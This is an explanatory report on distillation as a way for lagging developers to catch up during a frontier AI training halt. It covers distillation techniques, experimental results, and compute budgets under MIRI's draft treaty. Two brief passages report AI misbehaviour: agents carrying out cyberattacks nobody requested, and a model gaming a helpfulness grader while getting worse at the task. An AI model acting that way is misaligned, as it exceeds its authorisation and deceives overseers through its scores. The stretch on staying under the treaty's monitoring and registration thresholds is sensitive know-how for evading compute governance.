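# Catching up by distillation while frontier AI training is halted

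## What a training halt stops and what it leaves running

A training halt is a binding stop on AI training runs above a set size. Its supporters want to keep developers from building more powerful models until someone knows how to do so safely. The halt applies to new training and leaves existing models in place. A developer that trails the leaders can train its own models on the outputs of those existing models, a technique known as distillation. A common worry about halts is therefore that the leaders would stand still while everyone behind them caught up at little cost.

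### Training a model and running it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. In the first stage of training, pre-training, the network makes predictions about an enormous quantity of text, images and other data, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to make those predictions slightly better. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In the next stage, post-training, developers train the model further on selected examples, or let it attempt tasks and reward the good answers. This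 uses less computing than pre-training but a good deal of human labour.

Running the finished model is called inference. The model computes an answer to a prompt, and its weights no longer change. Pre-training must process billions or trillions of examples within a few months, correcting the weights throughout, so it needs thousands of chips working at once. A single answer needs only the finished weights and enough chips to hold them in memory. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives figures of 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the usual AI chip) to train a frontier model and a single cluster of a few GPUs to run it. A company with millions of customers still needs large data centres for inference, but those centres run many copies of the model, and any one copy could run elsewhere. The weights of the top openly published models take up about one terabyte, which fits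 on a portable hard drive.

Proposals cap the computing power used in training in large part because it is easier to control than data and algorithms, the other two sources of AI progress. Data and algorithms are information, which people can copy and hide. Chips are expensive physical objects with a narrow supply chain. According to the *Summary* of a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC fabricates them, and TSMC's most advanced machines come from one company, ASML. Inspectors can count chips and estimate how much arithmetic the chips have done. A compute cap limits how many arithmetic operations, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), a developer may use to train one model.

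The cap limits training compute as a proxy for capability, which is what its supporters care about. The relation between the two changes as better algorithms let smaller training runs reach the same capability. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, a range so wide that a cap set today might hold for years or fail quickly.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs or judgements of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. In the simplest case, a developer sends the teacher many thousands of questions, collects the answers, and trains the student to produce similar ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek did something like this in-house when it fine-tuned other models on worked solutions written by its reasoning model R1. The student's developer needs a teacher to query and a student that already has some ability, but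 does not need to know how the teacher works, hold its weights, or repeat the training that made it good.

### Halting and pacing

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed proposal for a halt. It contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would prohibit training runs above a FLOP threshold and require approval for medium-sized ones. They would also move large clusters of AI chips into monitored facilities, and restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or makes cheating easier to hide. People could keep using existing models. The halt would last until people learn how to build much stronger AI safely, which Scher and colleagues think may take decades. They say the political will for such an agreement does not exist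 today.

Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier development, and it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress" (Amodei, 2026). Its best-known advocate is Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, he argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with access much like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, and that democratic governments then seek to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

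The second essay, Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, appeared in November and turned the plan into principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess risks, submit models to testing and audits, and admit the embedded evaluators. The government would also set speed limits, including a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly stronger new model to improve future frontier models.

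Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The first reason he gives is that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and the others are the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely. Worry about followers is therefore a major part of his case against halting, but he still wants to slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reads him as holding that the United States has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions.

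Anthropic's first steps show how far apart the two policies are in practice. The company delayed a pre-training run by six weeks while its other research continued. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which that delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher, but a leader that paces itself this way is still advancing. Lifland draws the opposite conclusion from Amodei's about followers, arguing that getting the risk very low will take many years of slowdown and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. Lifland therefore thinks the United States should pause AI research and development soon and try hard for an international deal.

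### The catch-up argument

Laid out step by step, the argument that followers would catch up during a halt has four premises and a conclusion.

1. The models that exist when the halt begins survive it.
2. Followers can reach those models.
3. Learning from them takes so little compute that it fits under the cap.
4. The leader, barred from larger training runs, no longer moves away.
5. So the gap between leader and follower closes.

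Existing models would probably survive a training halt, because current treaty drafts allow them and inspectors would struggle to confirm that they had been deleted. MIRI's draft lets existing models run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) assumes that companies would have to give up frontier capabilities research but could keep serving the models they have. A stricter treaty could order deletion, but Barnett calls verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem, since ordinary training already leaves copies on many machines.

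Access depends on what companies sell and publish, and on how well they guard the rest. Some models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. Others are available only through an API, a paid interface through which programs send prompts and receive answers. A leader may also keep its strongest model to itself. Without theft, a follower is limited to the accessible frontier, the best model it can query or download, which may be well below the leader's best. Theft would remove that difference. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if rivals can take up most of it overnight by distilling models, stealing weights or copying algorithmic secrets. Release policies, security assessments and records of actual distillation are evidence on whether rivals can do so.

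The claim that distillation fits under the compute cap needs support from both compute figures and experiments. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation and the reuse of existing models among the ways to reach comparable capability with substantially less compute, possibly below regulatory thresholds. It also puts fine-tuning at typically less than 1% of the compute of pre-training. That figure leaves out the pre-training itself, so a follower still needs a decent base model from before the halt, either its own or a downloaded one. Fine-tuning also helps little if the student picks up the teacher's manner of answering without the ability behind it, and only tests of students against their teachers can show whether that has happened.

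A compute cap alone does not make the leader stand still. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that better training data and algorithms would continue to improve models under an upper limit on compute. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 capability gains have increasingly come from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, neither of which requires a record-sized pre-training run. A leader with more chips and researchers than its followers could keep improving by those routes and stay ahead. MIRI's draft restricts research as well as compute for this reason. If those restrictions work, they do hold the leader still, but in a halt that binds everyone they also hold back the follower's own research, which makes the follower more dependent on what it can learn from existing models. Under pacing, the leader still advances, but more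 slowly than before, and the gap may shrink, hold or even grow.

Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion doesn't specify how fast the gap closes or whether it closes completely. A student model might stop improving before it matches its teacher. Past measurements of the gap are only a partial guide because the leader was still advancing when they were made. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer ask instead what the gap would look like if the United States slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which rests on domestic compute, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other channels.

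A follower that relies heavily on distillation gains quickly at first, but a halt also stops the supply of better teacher models, so its gains from distillation end near the level of the best model it can access. A follower with strong research of its own doesn't have this limit, and would gain on a halted leader even if distillation were impossible. Evidence that followers depend on distillation therefore supports the fear that they will catch up cheaply, but weakens the fear that the leader will lose its lead entirely over a longer halt.

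### Catching up, passing and collapse

People who say that followers would "catch up" during a halt may mean that followers would reach the capped frontier, that they would pass it, or that the halt would collapse. These events have different causes.

The capped frontier is the highest capability level anyone reached before the halt. When a follower reaches it, one more developer has a model about as good as the leader's. That matters for misuse and for the balance of power, but nobody has built anything stronger than what existed when the halt began.

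A follower cannot easily pass the capped frontier by imitation alone. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a pause between two rival powers. The model divides the follower's progress into its own research and diffusion from the leader, a broad term for knowledge that spreads outward from the frontier. Diffusion is proportional to the gap between the two, so it slows as the follower draws near and stops when they are level. After that, the follower advances only through its own research. A follower that passes the leader's frozen position may still lose the contest. In one of the paper's scenarios, a follower secretly breaks a 36-month pause and overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and is still first to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The scenario's numbers are illustrative assumptions, so it shows that this outcome is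 possible but not how likely it is.

The collapse of a treaty is a political event, and it can happen even if the gap between leader and follower hasn't changed. In Gan's scenario, both sides comply and keep buying chips throughout the pause. Secretly racing to the frontier would therefore take less time each month, leaving the other side less time to respond. Adequate monitoring grows more expensive, and eventually it may cost more than the agreement is worth to one of the parties. A follower could also catch up while the treaty stays intact.

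Whom the halt binds determines which of these events the catch-up argument threatens. In a one-sided halt, only the leader stops. The follower faces no cap, so the third premise hardly matters. It can distil existing models to save time and then surpass them with ordinary large training runs. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and the pause would not make that company stop there.

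In a mutual halt, the same training cap applies to the leader and the follower. A central question is then whether distillation fits under the cap. A follower that reaches the capped frontier cannot lawfully go further with a larger training run, so the concern shifts to breakout, in which a country leaves the halt and builds a prohibited model before others can respond. A follower that has already caught up would be better placed to do this.

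Real agreements may fall between a mutual halt and a one-sided one, binding their members but not other countries. Scher and colleagues expect that a deal between the United States and China without global enforcement would last only until the next closest developer caught up, probably in a couple of years.

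## How a student model learns from a stronger one, and how close it gets

The catch-up argument relies on a follower being able to use access to a strong model to improve its own. How well this works depends on what the follower can get from the teacher model and on the student model it starts with.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. Distillation changes the student's weights to shift these probabilities, guided by text the teacher has written, the teacher's own probabilities, or the teacher's assessment of the student's work.

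### Training on the teacher's answers

Once the developer has collected the teacher's answers and thrown out any that are visibly wrong, a training program runs each one through the student token by token. At every position the student has some probability q for the token that the teacher actually wrote, and the program computes the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −log q, added up over all the tokens of the answer

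The loss at each position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the student gave the teacher's token, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The program adjusts the student's weights to lower the total loss over the answer, then moves on to the next answer. Pre-training on web pages uses the same calculation, with human text in place of the teacher's.

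This method needs only text from the teacher, and sometimes the developer can get that text without querying the teacher at all. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues built a broad dataset of ChatGPT's answers entirely from conversations and collections that other people had already posted online.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

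A written answer records one choice at each position and discards the rest of the teacher's distribution. If the developer can see the whole distribution, the student can learn to match it. The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Where P is the teacher's distribution and Q the student's,

KL(P‖Q) = the sum, over every token v, of P(v) × log [P(v) / Q(v)]

The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose a sentence begins "They cancelled the match because of the" and the next word can be only one of three.

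| Next word | Teacher, P | Student, Q | P × log (P/Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| rain | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.416 |
| snow | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| sun | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.139 |
| **Total** | 1 | 1 | **0.277** |

If training moves the student to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the divergence drops to 0.040.

Matching the teacher's full distribution corrects the student more accurately on each example than training on plain text does. Suppose the developer had only a written answer containing the word "rain". Cross-entropy would then raise the student's probability for "rain" and lower it for both other words, even though the student already had "snow" exactly right. Matching the full distribution leaves "snow" unchanged. Over a great many sampled answers, the two methods have the same effect, because the teacher would write "snow" three times in ten and those answers would raise its probability again. The student can therefore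 learn the same information from text, but needs more examples to do so.

The method works during pre-training as well as afterwards. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) pre-trained students entirely this way, using the teacher's distribution as the target instead of the single correct next token. Some developers first flatten the teacher's and student's distributions with a setting called temperature, so that unlikely tokens count for more, but Busbridge and colleagues got their best students without this flattening.

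To train a student on the teacher's probabilities, the developer needs them for the whole vocabulary, and the standard method also requires both models to divide text into the same tokens. Gudibande and colleagues noted in 2023 that commercial APIs hid next-token probabilities. Yang, Liu and colleagues write in *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) that most distillation of language models uses written answers instead, because getting the full distribution is often expensive or infeasible.

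### Letting the student write and the teacher score

Training on the teacher's text gives the student few examples of how to recover from its own mistakes, and better text can't fix this. In use, the student continues from its own words, including those mistakes. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a description of a post-training system, notes that the student "would rarely produce on its own" the text it learned from.

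On-policy distillation reverses the roles. The student writes an answer, and the teacher reads it and reports how likely it would have been to choose each token. The penalty for a token is

log Q(token) − log P(token)

In the table's example, a student that writes "sun" receives a penalty of 1.39, because it gave the word four times the probability that the teacher did. Writing "rain" brings a reward of 0.69, and writing "snow" brings neither a reward nor a penalty. The average penalty, weighted by how often the student writes each word, is 0.347. This is the reverse KL, which is the KL divergence with P and Q swapped. It mainly penalises the student for writing words to which the teacher gives a low probability.

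On-policy distillation scores every token, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning on maths problems gives one mark for a whole answer. Yang and colleagues compared on-policy distillation with training on the teacher's written solutions. Their teacher had 30 billion parameters (individual weights) and averaged 59.7% on four sets of competition maths problems. A student with 4 billion parameters started at 15.4% and reached 35.1% with written solutions and 42.6% with on-policy distillation. A student with 1.7 billion parameters started at 8.8% and reached 13.5% with written solutions and 23.1% with on-policy distillation.

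The teacher must return probabilities for tokens the student wrote, which a text-only interface doesn't provide. One probability per position can be enough. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* that scoring only the token the student had written worked about as well as comparing the 16 or 64 most likely candidates at each position. Yang and colleagues also cite "black-box" versions that don't need the teacher's probabilities.

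Developers can combine the methods. Li and colleagues first trained a small student on 200,000 answers written by the teacher, then switched to on-policy distillation. That student ended well ahead of one that had skipped the first stage, and the difference persisted throughout training.

### The teacher as grader and task-writer

A teacher can also help by writing the exercises, without the student copying its answers. Gudibande and colleagues started with ten question-and-answer pairs about Wikipedia topics, repeatedly showed ChatGPT five of them, and asked for similar but different pairs until they had 6,000 more.

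The teacher can also grade the student's work. The student writes several answers to the same question, the teacher grades them, and reinforcement learning makes the better ones more probable. In one widely used scheme, an answer's weight in training is its grade minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in four is right, it gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The teacher can give grades as text, so ordinary API access is enough. Finer versions need more information. *OPOD* (2026) bases part of the reward on how much the student's reasoning raises the teacher's probability of the correct answer, so the developer needs the teacher's probabilities and an answer key.

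*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on training its reasoning model, says that model graders were dependable for checking short answers against a known solution but did not carry over well to essays and other open-ended work, where correctness is a matter of judgement. DeepSeek also saw a model exploit a grader that scored helpfulness, as its grades kept rising while it got worse at competitive programming.

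### Records of an agent at work

An agent is a model that works in steps and uses tools such as a web search or a program interpreter. The record of a task contains the model's thoughts, its actions, and the observations that came back. The developer runs the teacher on a few thousand tasks, keeps the records that ended in a correct answer, and trains the student on them with the same cross-entropy loss. The loss is computed only on the thoughts and actions, because the observations came from outside the model.

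This again needs only text, but the text has to include the stronger model's reasoning. If the provider hides that reasoning, the follower gets only the actions.

| Method | Text only | Token probabilities | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on written answers | Enough | Not needed | Not needed |
| Matching the full distribution | Not enough, though many sampled answers approximate it | Needed for the whole vocabulary | Not needed, but they supply the probabilities |
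| On-policy distillation | Enough for black-box versions only | Needed for the tokens the student wrote | Not needed, but they supply the probabilities |
| Grading answers and writing tasks | Enough | Needed for some finer grading | Not needed |
| Training on agent records | Enough, if it includes the thoughts | Not needed | Not needed |

Anyone who has a model's weights can compute its probabilities for any text, so every method in the table can be used with an open-weight teacher. Some developers also publish the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and Yang and colleagues got better small students when they could also compare the teacher with that earlier version.

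Withholding probabilities makes distillation less efficient, as the gap between 35.1% and 42.6% suggests, but most methods still work without them. DeepSeek used only text to train its distilled R1 models, among the best-known successes of distillation.

### From copied style to copied reasoning

In early 2023 many people in the technology industry believed that open models had nearly caught up with closed ones by imitating them. Gudibande and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. About 70 crowd workers then compared these models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which. They rated roughly 70% of the imitators' answers as equal or better.

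Benchmarks gave a very different result. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, ChatGPT scored 31. Broad imitation lowered the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 20 to 15 and the 7-billion-parameter model's from 17 to 10. The students had acquired ChatGPT's manner. When ChatGPT produced a list, the base model did so 13% of the time before training and 81% afterwards. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Crowd workers without specialist knowledge took confident, well-organised answers for correct ones.

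Gudibande and colleagues argued that a model gets most of its knowledge in pre-training and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to draw on that knowledge. Their imitation data amounted to perhaps a thousandth of a pre-training dataset, so they thought it unreasonable to expect that data to close the gap with the stronger model. A better base model helped much more than extra imitation data.

In the same experiment, imitation did work when the training examples resembled the test, a result people quote less often. When the students trained only on the 6,000 questions written in the style of Natural Questions, the larger one's score rose from 20 to 27, closing 7 of the 11 points between it and ChatGPT.

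The models in that experiment are long obsolete, and DeepSeek's results of January 2025 seem to reverse its conclusion. The company used its 671-billion-parameter model R1 to generate 800,000 samples, many of them long worked solutions. It then fine-tuned open Qwen and Llama models on these samples, with no reinforcement learning on the students. The scores below are percentages of problems solved on the first attempt.

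| Model | AIME 2024 (competition maths) | GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student, Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Student, Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Student, Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student, Llama 70B | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Teacher, R1 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The 32-billion-parameter student, about a twentieth of R1's size, reached 91% of its teacher's score in maths and 87% in science and in programming. Distillation greatly improved the student's ability, not just its style. In *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models*, Wani, Page and colleagues (2026) measured a score of 10% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same maths test, against 50.4% for DeepSeek's distilled version.

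DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could do as well without a teacher. It trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning alone. That model scored 47.0% on the maths test, while the distilled one scored 72.6%. The advantage of distillation isn't always so large. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compares results from DeepSeek and the French company Mistral. DeepSeek's averages were 71.55 for distillation and 58.45 for reinforcement learning alone, while Mistral's were 60.71 and 58.91.

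R1's students depart less from the 2023 finding than they seem to. DeepSeek trained them mostly on worked reasoning and reported their scores only on maths, programming and science problems, so the test again resembled the training. It published R1's own results on many other benchmarks, including one on obscure facts where R1 scored only 30.1%, but gave none of these for the students. The students' scores are strong evidence that the kinds of reasoning tested transfer, but they don't show how much else transferred.

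### Student size and the choice of teacher

Scores in the table rise with the size of the student and then level off short of the teacher. Busbridge and colleagues, at Apple and the University of Oxford, studied that shortfall systematically. They trained teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens and measured each model's cross-entropy on ordinary English text. Then they fitted a formula, which in simplified form reads

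student's loss = teacher's loss + g × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

N is the number of parameters in the student, D is the number of tokens in its distillation training, and A, B and the exponents are positive constants estimated from the runs. The factor g depends on how good the teacher is compared with what the student could have achieved by itself. The formula predicted losses to within about 1%.

If the student is small, A/N^α stays large because a model with few parameters can't represent all the patterns in the teacher's distribution. More distillation data shrinks only the other term.

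Because of the factor g, a stronger teacher can produce a worse student, an effect researchers call the capacity gap. As the teacher improves, its own loss falls, which helps the student, but g rises because the teacher's distribution becomes harder for a weak student to reproduce. Past some point, the rise in g outweighs the fall in the teacher's loss. A follower with a modest base model may therefore gain nothing by switching from a good teacher to the best one available.

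Busbridge and colleagues also found that distillation loses its advantage over ordinary pre-training once the student has enough data and compute. They measured how well models predict text, and models that differ only slightly on that measure can differ greatly in skill at a particular task.

Experiments on maths problems show that a teacher's score is a poor guide to how much a student will learn, even when size isn't the obstacle. Li and colleagues tried two teachers on the same 1.5-billion-parameter student. With a teacher of the same size that had been improved by reinforcement learning, the student closed more than 80% of the gap between them. With a 7-billion-parameter teacher that scored slightly higher, the student didn't improve at all. They then used the improved 1.5-billion-parameter model as the student and the 7-billion-parameter model as its teacher, and the student lost roughly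 all its gains from reinforcement learning.

Their explanation is that the 7-billion-parameter model came from the same training recipe as the original student, so it had nothing new to teach despite its higher scores. Teachers that had gained further skills after that training did pass them on. They also found that a student can't use corrections from a teacher that reasons too differently. These results all come from small models solving maths problems, so the pattern may be weaker in larger ones.

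*Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) includes a short proof that suggests another reason for the shortfall. Matching the teacher more closely at one token does not necessarily raise the student's chance of solving the problem, because the student has to write the rest of the solution itself. For example, the teacher may assign a high probability to an elegant first step that only a model of its own ability can follow through, when a weaker student would do better with a less elegant one.

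A student can match its teacher when both are the same size and started as the same model. Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to turn a 4-billion-parameter model into a maths specialist, then used on-policy distillation to transfer the skill to the original model. The specialist scored 46.0%, and the student rose from 15.4% to 46.5%.

A well-resourced follower falls somewhere between these cases. It can train a student much bigger than any of those above, the largest of which has 70 billion parameters, but the student would not share the teacher's pre-training. Experiments with small students probably understate how close a strong follower could come, although size isn't all that matters. DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter Llama did slightly worse in maths than its 32-billion-parameter Qwen.

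### Agents that get stuck

Long tasks are harder to teach than single answers. In *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents*, Cao, Sathe and colleagues (October 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the teacher. They collected 3,000 records of it solving maths problems and 3,000 of it answering questions by searching the web, kept the successful ones, and used them to train eight student models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters each.

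The students learned to use the tools but tended to stall. When a search found nothing, a student would search again in almost the same words, turn after turn, while GPT-4.1 changed its approach. Cao and colleagues measured this repetition by comparing each turn with every earlier one and taking the highest overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap could come close to 0.9 in distilled students. Repetition was worse in smaller students and longer runs, and it appeared even on tasks the students had trained on.

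The likely cause is that successful records show the teacher making progress, so a student rarely sees what to do when it is stuck, and its errors compound. The same problem motivates on-policy distillation. Li and colleagues let a teacher take over solutions that a student had begun, and measured how much more often the teacher then reached the right answer than the student did. The teacher's advantage was 37 percentage points after 1,000 tokens of the student's work, but only 2 points after 16,000. By then the text was so unlike anything the teacher would have written that the teacher's guidance helped little.

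Cao and colleagues repaired part of the damage by having the student attempt the training tasks itself and penalising attempts that repeated themselves more than the teacher's record did or ended in a wrong answer. This raised the best student's average on the two familiar kinds of task from 74.2% to 78.0%, compared with 80.7% for GPT-4.1. Simply discouraging repeated words didn't help, and neither did shortening the teacher's records. The repair used the existing records and the student's own attempts, so a follower could apply it after losing access to the teacher.

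These runs lasted at most ten turns, so they are weak evidence about agents that work for hundreds of steps, although the trend with length suggests that imitation alone would do worse at that length.

### Why breadth is harder to transfer than a tested skill

In the agent experiment, Cao and colleagues also tested how well the students' new skills transferred to harder maths problems and a different set of search questions. Before training, the strongest student, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, was 25 points behind GPT-4.1 on both the familiar and the unfamiliar tasks. Plain imitation closed about three-quarters of the gap on the familiar tasks and about half on the unfamiliar ones. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the figures were 42% and 17%. On the hardest maths problems, the Llama model's score fell from 14.6% before distillation to 12.6% after it.

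A skill such as solving competition problems relies on a limited number of recurring methods. A few hundred thousand worked solutions can include many examples of each method, which the student can learn and reuse. But much of a frontier model's breadth consists of separate facts and habits suited to particular situations. Learning one obscure fact does little to help with the next, so the follower has to ask the stronger model about each one, and must first know what to ask. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that broadly matching ChatGPT by imitation would take an enormous and far more varied dataset, closer in scale to pre-training.

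The follower's own pre-training supplies much of the broad knowledge a model needs, since the web is open to everyone. Distillation adds most when the student has that knowledge but lacks a particular way of using it. Benchmark scores tend to overstate the ability of distilled models, because developers choose the distillation prompts with known tests in mind and the models' gaps are in areas nobody has tested.

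### Passing the teacher

*Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that a student that only imitates will copy its teacher's errors and may unlearn correct habits that the teacher lacks. A follower can go beyond imitation where answers can be checked without the teacher. A program can compare a maths result with the known solution or run a piece of code, and training can then reinforce whatever worked, including approaches the teacher would never have tried. *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation*, by Shi, Ermon and colleagues (2026), builds such checks into distillation. If the answers the teacher favours also tend to be correct, the method sets the student a target beyond the teacher's own distribution, and if they tend to be wrong, it moves the target the other way. Yang and colleagues got a student to outperform a teacher of the same size, by 48.0% to 46.0%, by exaggerating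 the changes that reinforcement learning had made to the teacher. With the same method, their smaller students scored only 25.4% and 45.3%, far below the 30-billion-parameter model's 59.7%. A smaller student can sometimes outperform its teacher, however. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which a 770-million-parameter model outperformed its 540-billion-parameter teacher. The "ceiling" is thus a limit on what a given student can get from imitation, and it holds best for work that nobody can check automatically. In maths and programming, a follower that has reached its teacher's level can continue with its own reinforcement learning for as long as it has the compute and is free to use it.

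## What distillation costs under a training-compute cap

For most runs, two rules of thumb are enough to check whether distillation fits under a mutual halt's training-compute cap. It is harder to decide which computation should count toward the cap.

### Estimating the arithmetic

When a language model reads or writes a token, each parameter it uses takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Generating text therefore costs, in FLOP, about

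2 × parameters × tokens

Training on the same text costs about three times as much, because the program must also work backwards through the network to find how each weight should change:

6 × parameters × tokens

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the training formula to developers who need to estimate their own compute. For models that use only part of the network for each token, the parameter count should include only the active parameters. Both formulas leave out some computation that grows with the length of the text, so long worked solutions take rather more compute than the formulas give.

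MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP. Only allowed runs above 10^22 FLOP would need advance approval. Any further training of a model that existed before the treaty would count as post-training, which has a separate limit because many of those models already took more than 10^24 FLOP to build.

Suppose a follower fine-tunes an old model with 30 billion active parameters. Each training token takes 6 × 30 billion, or 1.8 × 10^11, FLOP. The post-training limit allows about 560 billion tokens, and the follower can use the first 56 billion without approval.

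| Student's active parameters | Tokens within 10^22 FLOP (no approval) | Tokens within 10^23 FLOP (post-training limit) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 208 billion | 2.1 trillion |
| 30 billion | 56 billion | 556 billion |
| 70 billion | 24 billion | 238 billion |
| 200 billion | 8 billion | 83 billion |

A follower could also train a new student from scratch under the higher limit of 10^24 FLOP, which is enough to train a 30-billion-parameter model on 5.6 trillion tokens. The Commission's worked examples include small models trained on as many as 36 trillion tokens, and training a 30-billion-parameter model on that many would take 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Most followers would do better to start from a base model trained before the halt.

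### What published runs used

Published distillation runs are small by these standards. Gudibande and colleagues' largest imitation dataset had 150 million tokens. Training their 13-billion-parameter student on it for one pass takes 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, about a thousandth of the level at which monitoring starts.

DeepSeek's R1 students are a better test because they gained in ability. If their 800,000 training samples averaged 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, one pass over the set would cover 4 to 8 billion tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter student, that would take 0.8 to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP. Three passes would use less than 5 × 10^21 FLOP, which is half the monitoring level.

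Scher and colleagues estimate that training R1 itself took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which their draft would now prohibit. So a follower with an old base model could get most of R1's score in competition maths with roughly a thousandth of that compute, and would not have to tell anyone.

Learning the same skill without a teacher takes more compute. If each of the 10,000 or so steps of reinforcement learning in DeepSeek's comparison run used 500 answers of 8,000 tokens, the model wrote and trained on 40 billion tokens, which took about 10^22 FLOP. The number and length of the answers are guesses, but on any plausible figures, learning from a teacher took much less compute, and it also gave a better result.

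The largest distillation experiments in the research literature reach the monitored range. A run combining the largest student (12.6 billion parameters) and the largest dataset (512 billion tokens) in Busbridge and colleagues' study would take 3.9 × 10^22 FLOP. But these experiments pre-trained students from scratch, which takes far more text than adding skills to a finished model.

These figures support the premise for skills that a few billion tokens can teach. They are weaker evidence about matching a frontier model in every skill, which might take a dataset closer in size to those used in pre-training. The post-training limit would let a 30-billion-parameter student train on perhaps a hundred times DeepSeek's data, and nobody has published an attempt at broad imitation on that scale. The table also shows that larger students can train on less data under the cap, so it most restricts the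 students that could come closest to their teachers.

### Sixteen chips for a week

Under the draft, owners must register any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips and keep it in a monitored facility. Smaller clusters can stay where they are. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which is a lot for a hobbyist but very little for a company or a government laboratory.

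Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years, assuming low-precision arithmetic and chips that are busy half the time. They chose the cluster size so that people using undeclared chips could reach the monitoring level but would find it impractical to reach the prohibited level.

That reasoning works for training a model from scratch, but less well for distillation. The ban on distillation starts at 10^23 FLOP, which the same 16 chips would reach in about 73 days. A run of that length would break the treaty if its owner failed to report it, but no inspector would be monitoring the chips. The R1-style run on a 32-billion-parameter student would take three or four days and break no rule.

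For some student models, memory is a tighter constraint than arithmetic. In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) amended the definition so that owners must also register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. The change was meant to stop people from linking many small clusters over the internet, but it also affects distillation. Ordinary training needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because it stores running calculations alongside the weights, so 1,280 gigabytes can hold a student of at most 80 billion parameters, including those inactive for a given token. Methods that freeze most of the weights and train a small addition need much less memory, so a follower could still modify a larger model in a limited way.

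### What the draft leaves out of the count

All the budgets so far cover only the student's training. Running the teacher also takes compute, and a large teacher can use more than training the student does.

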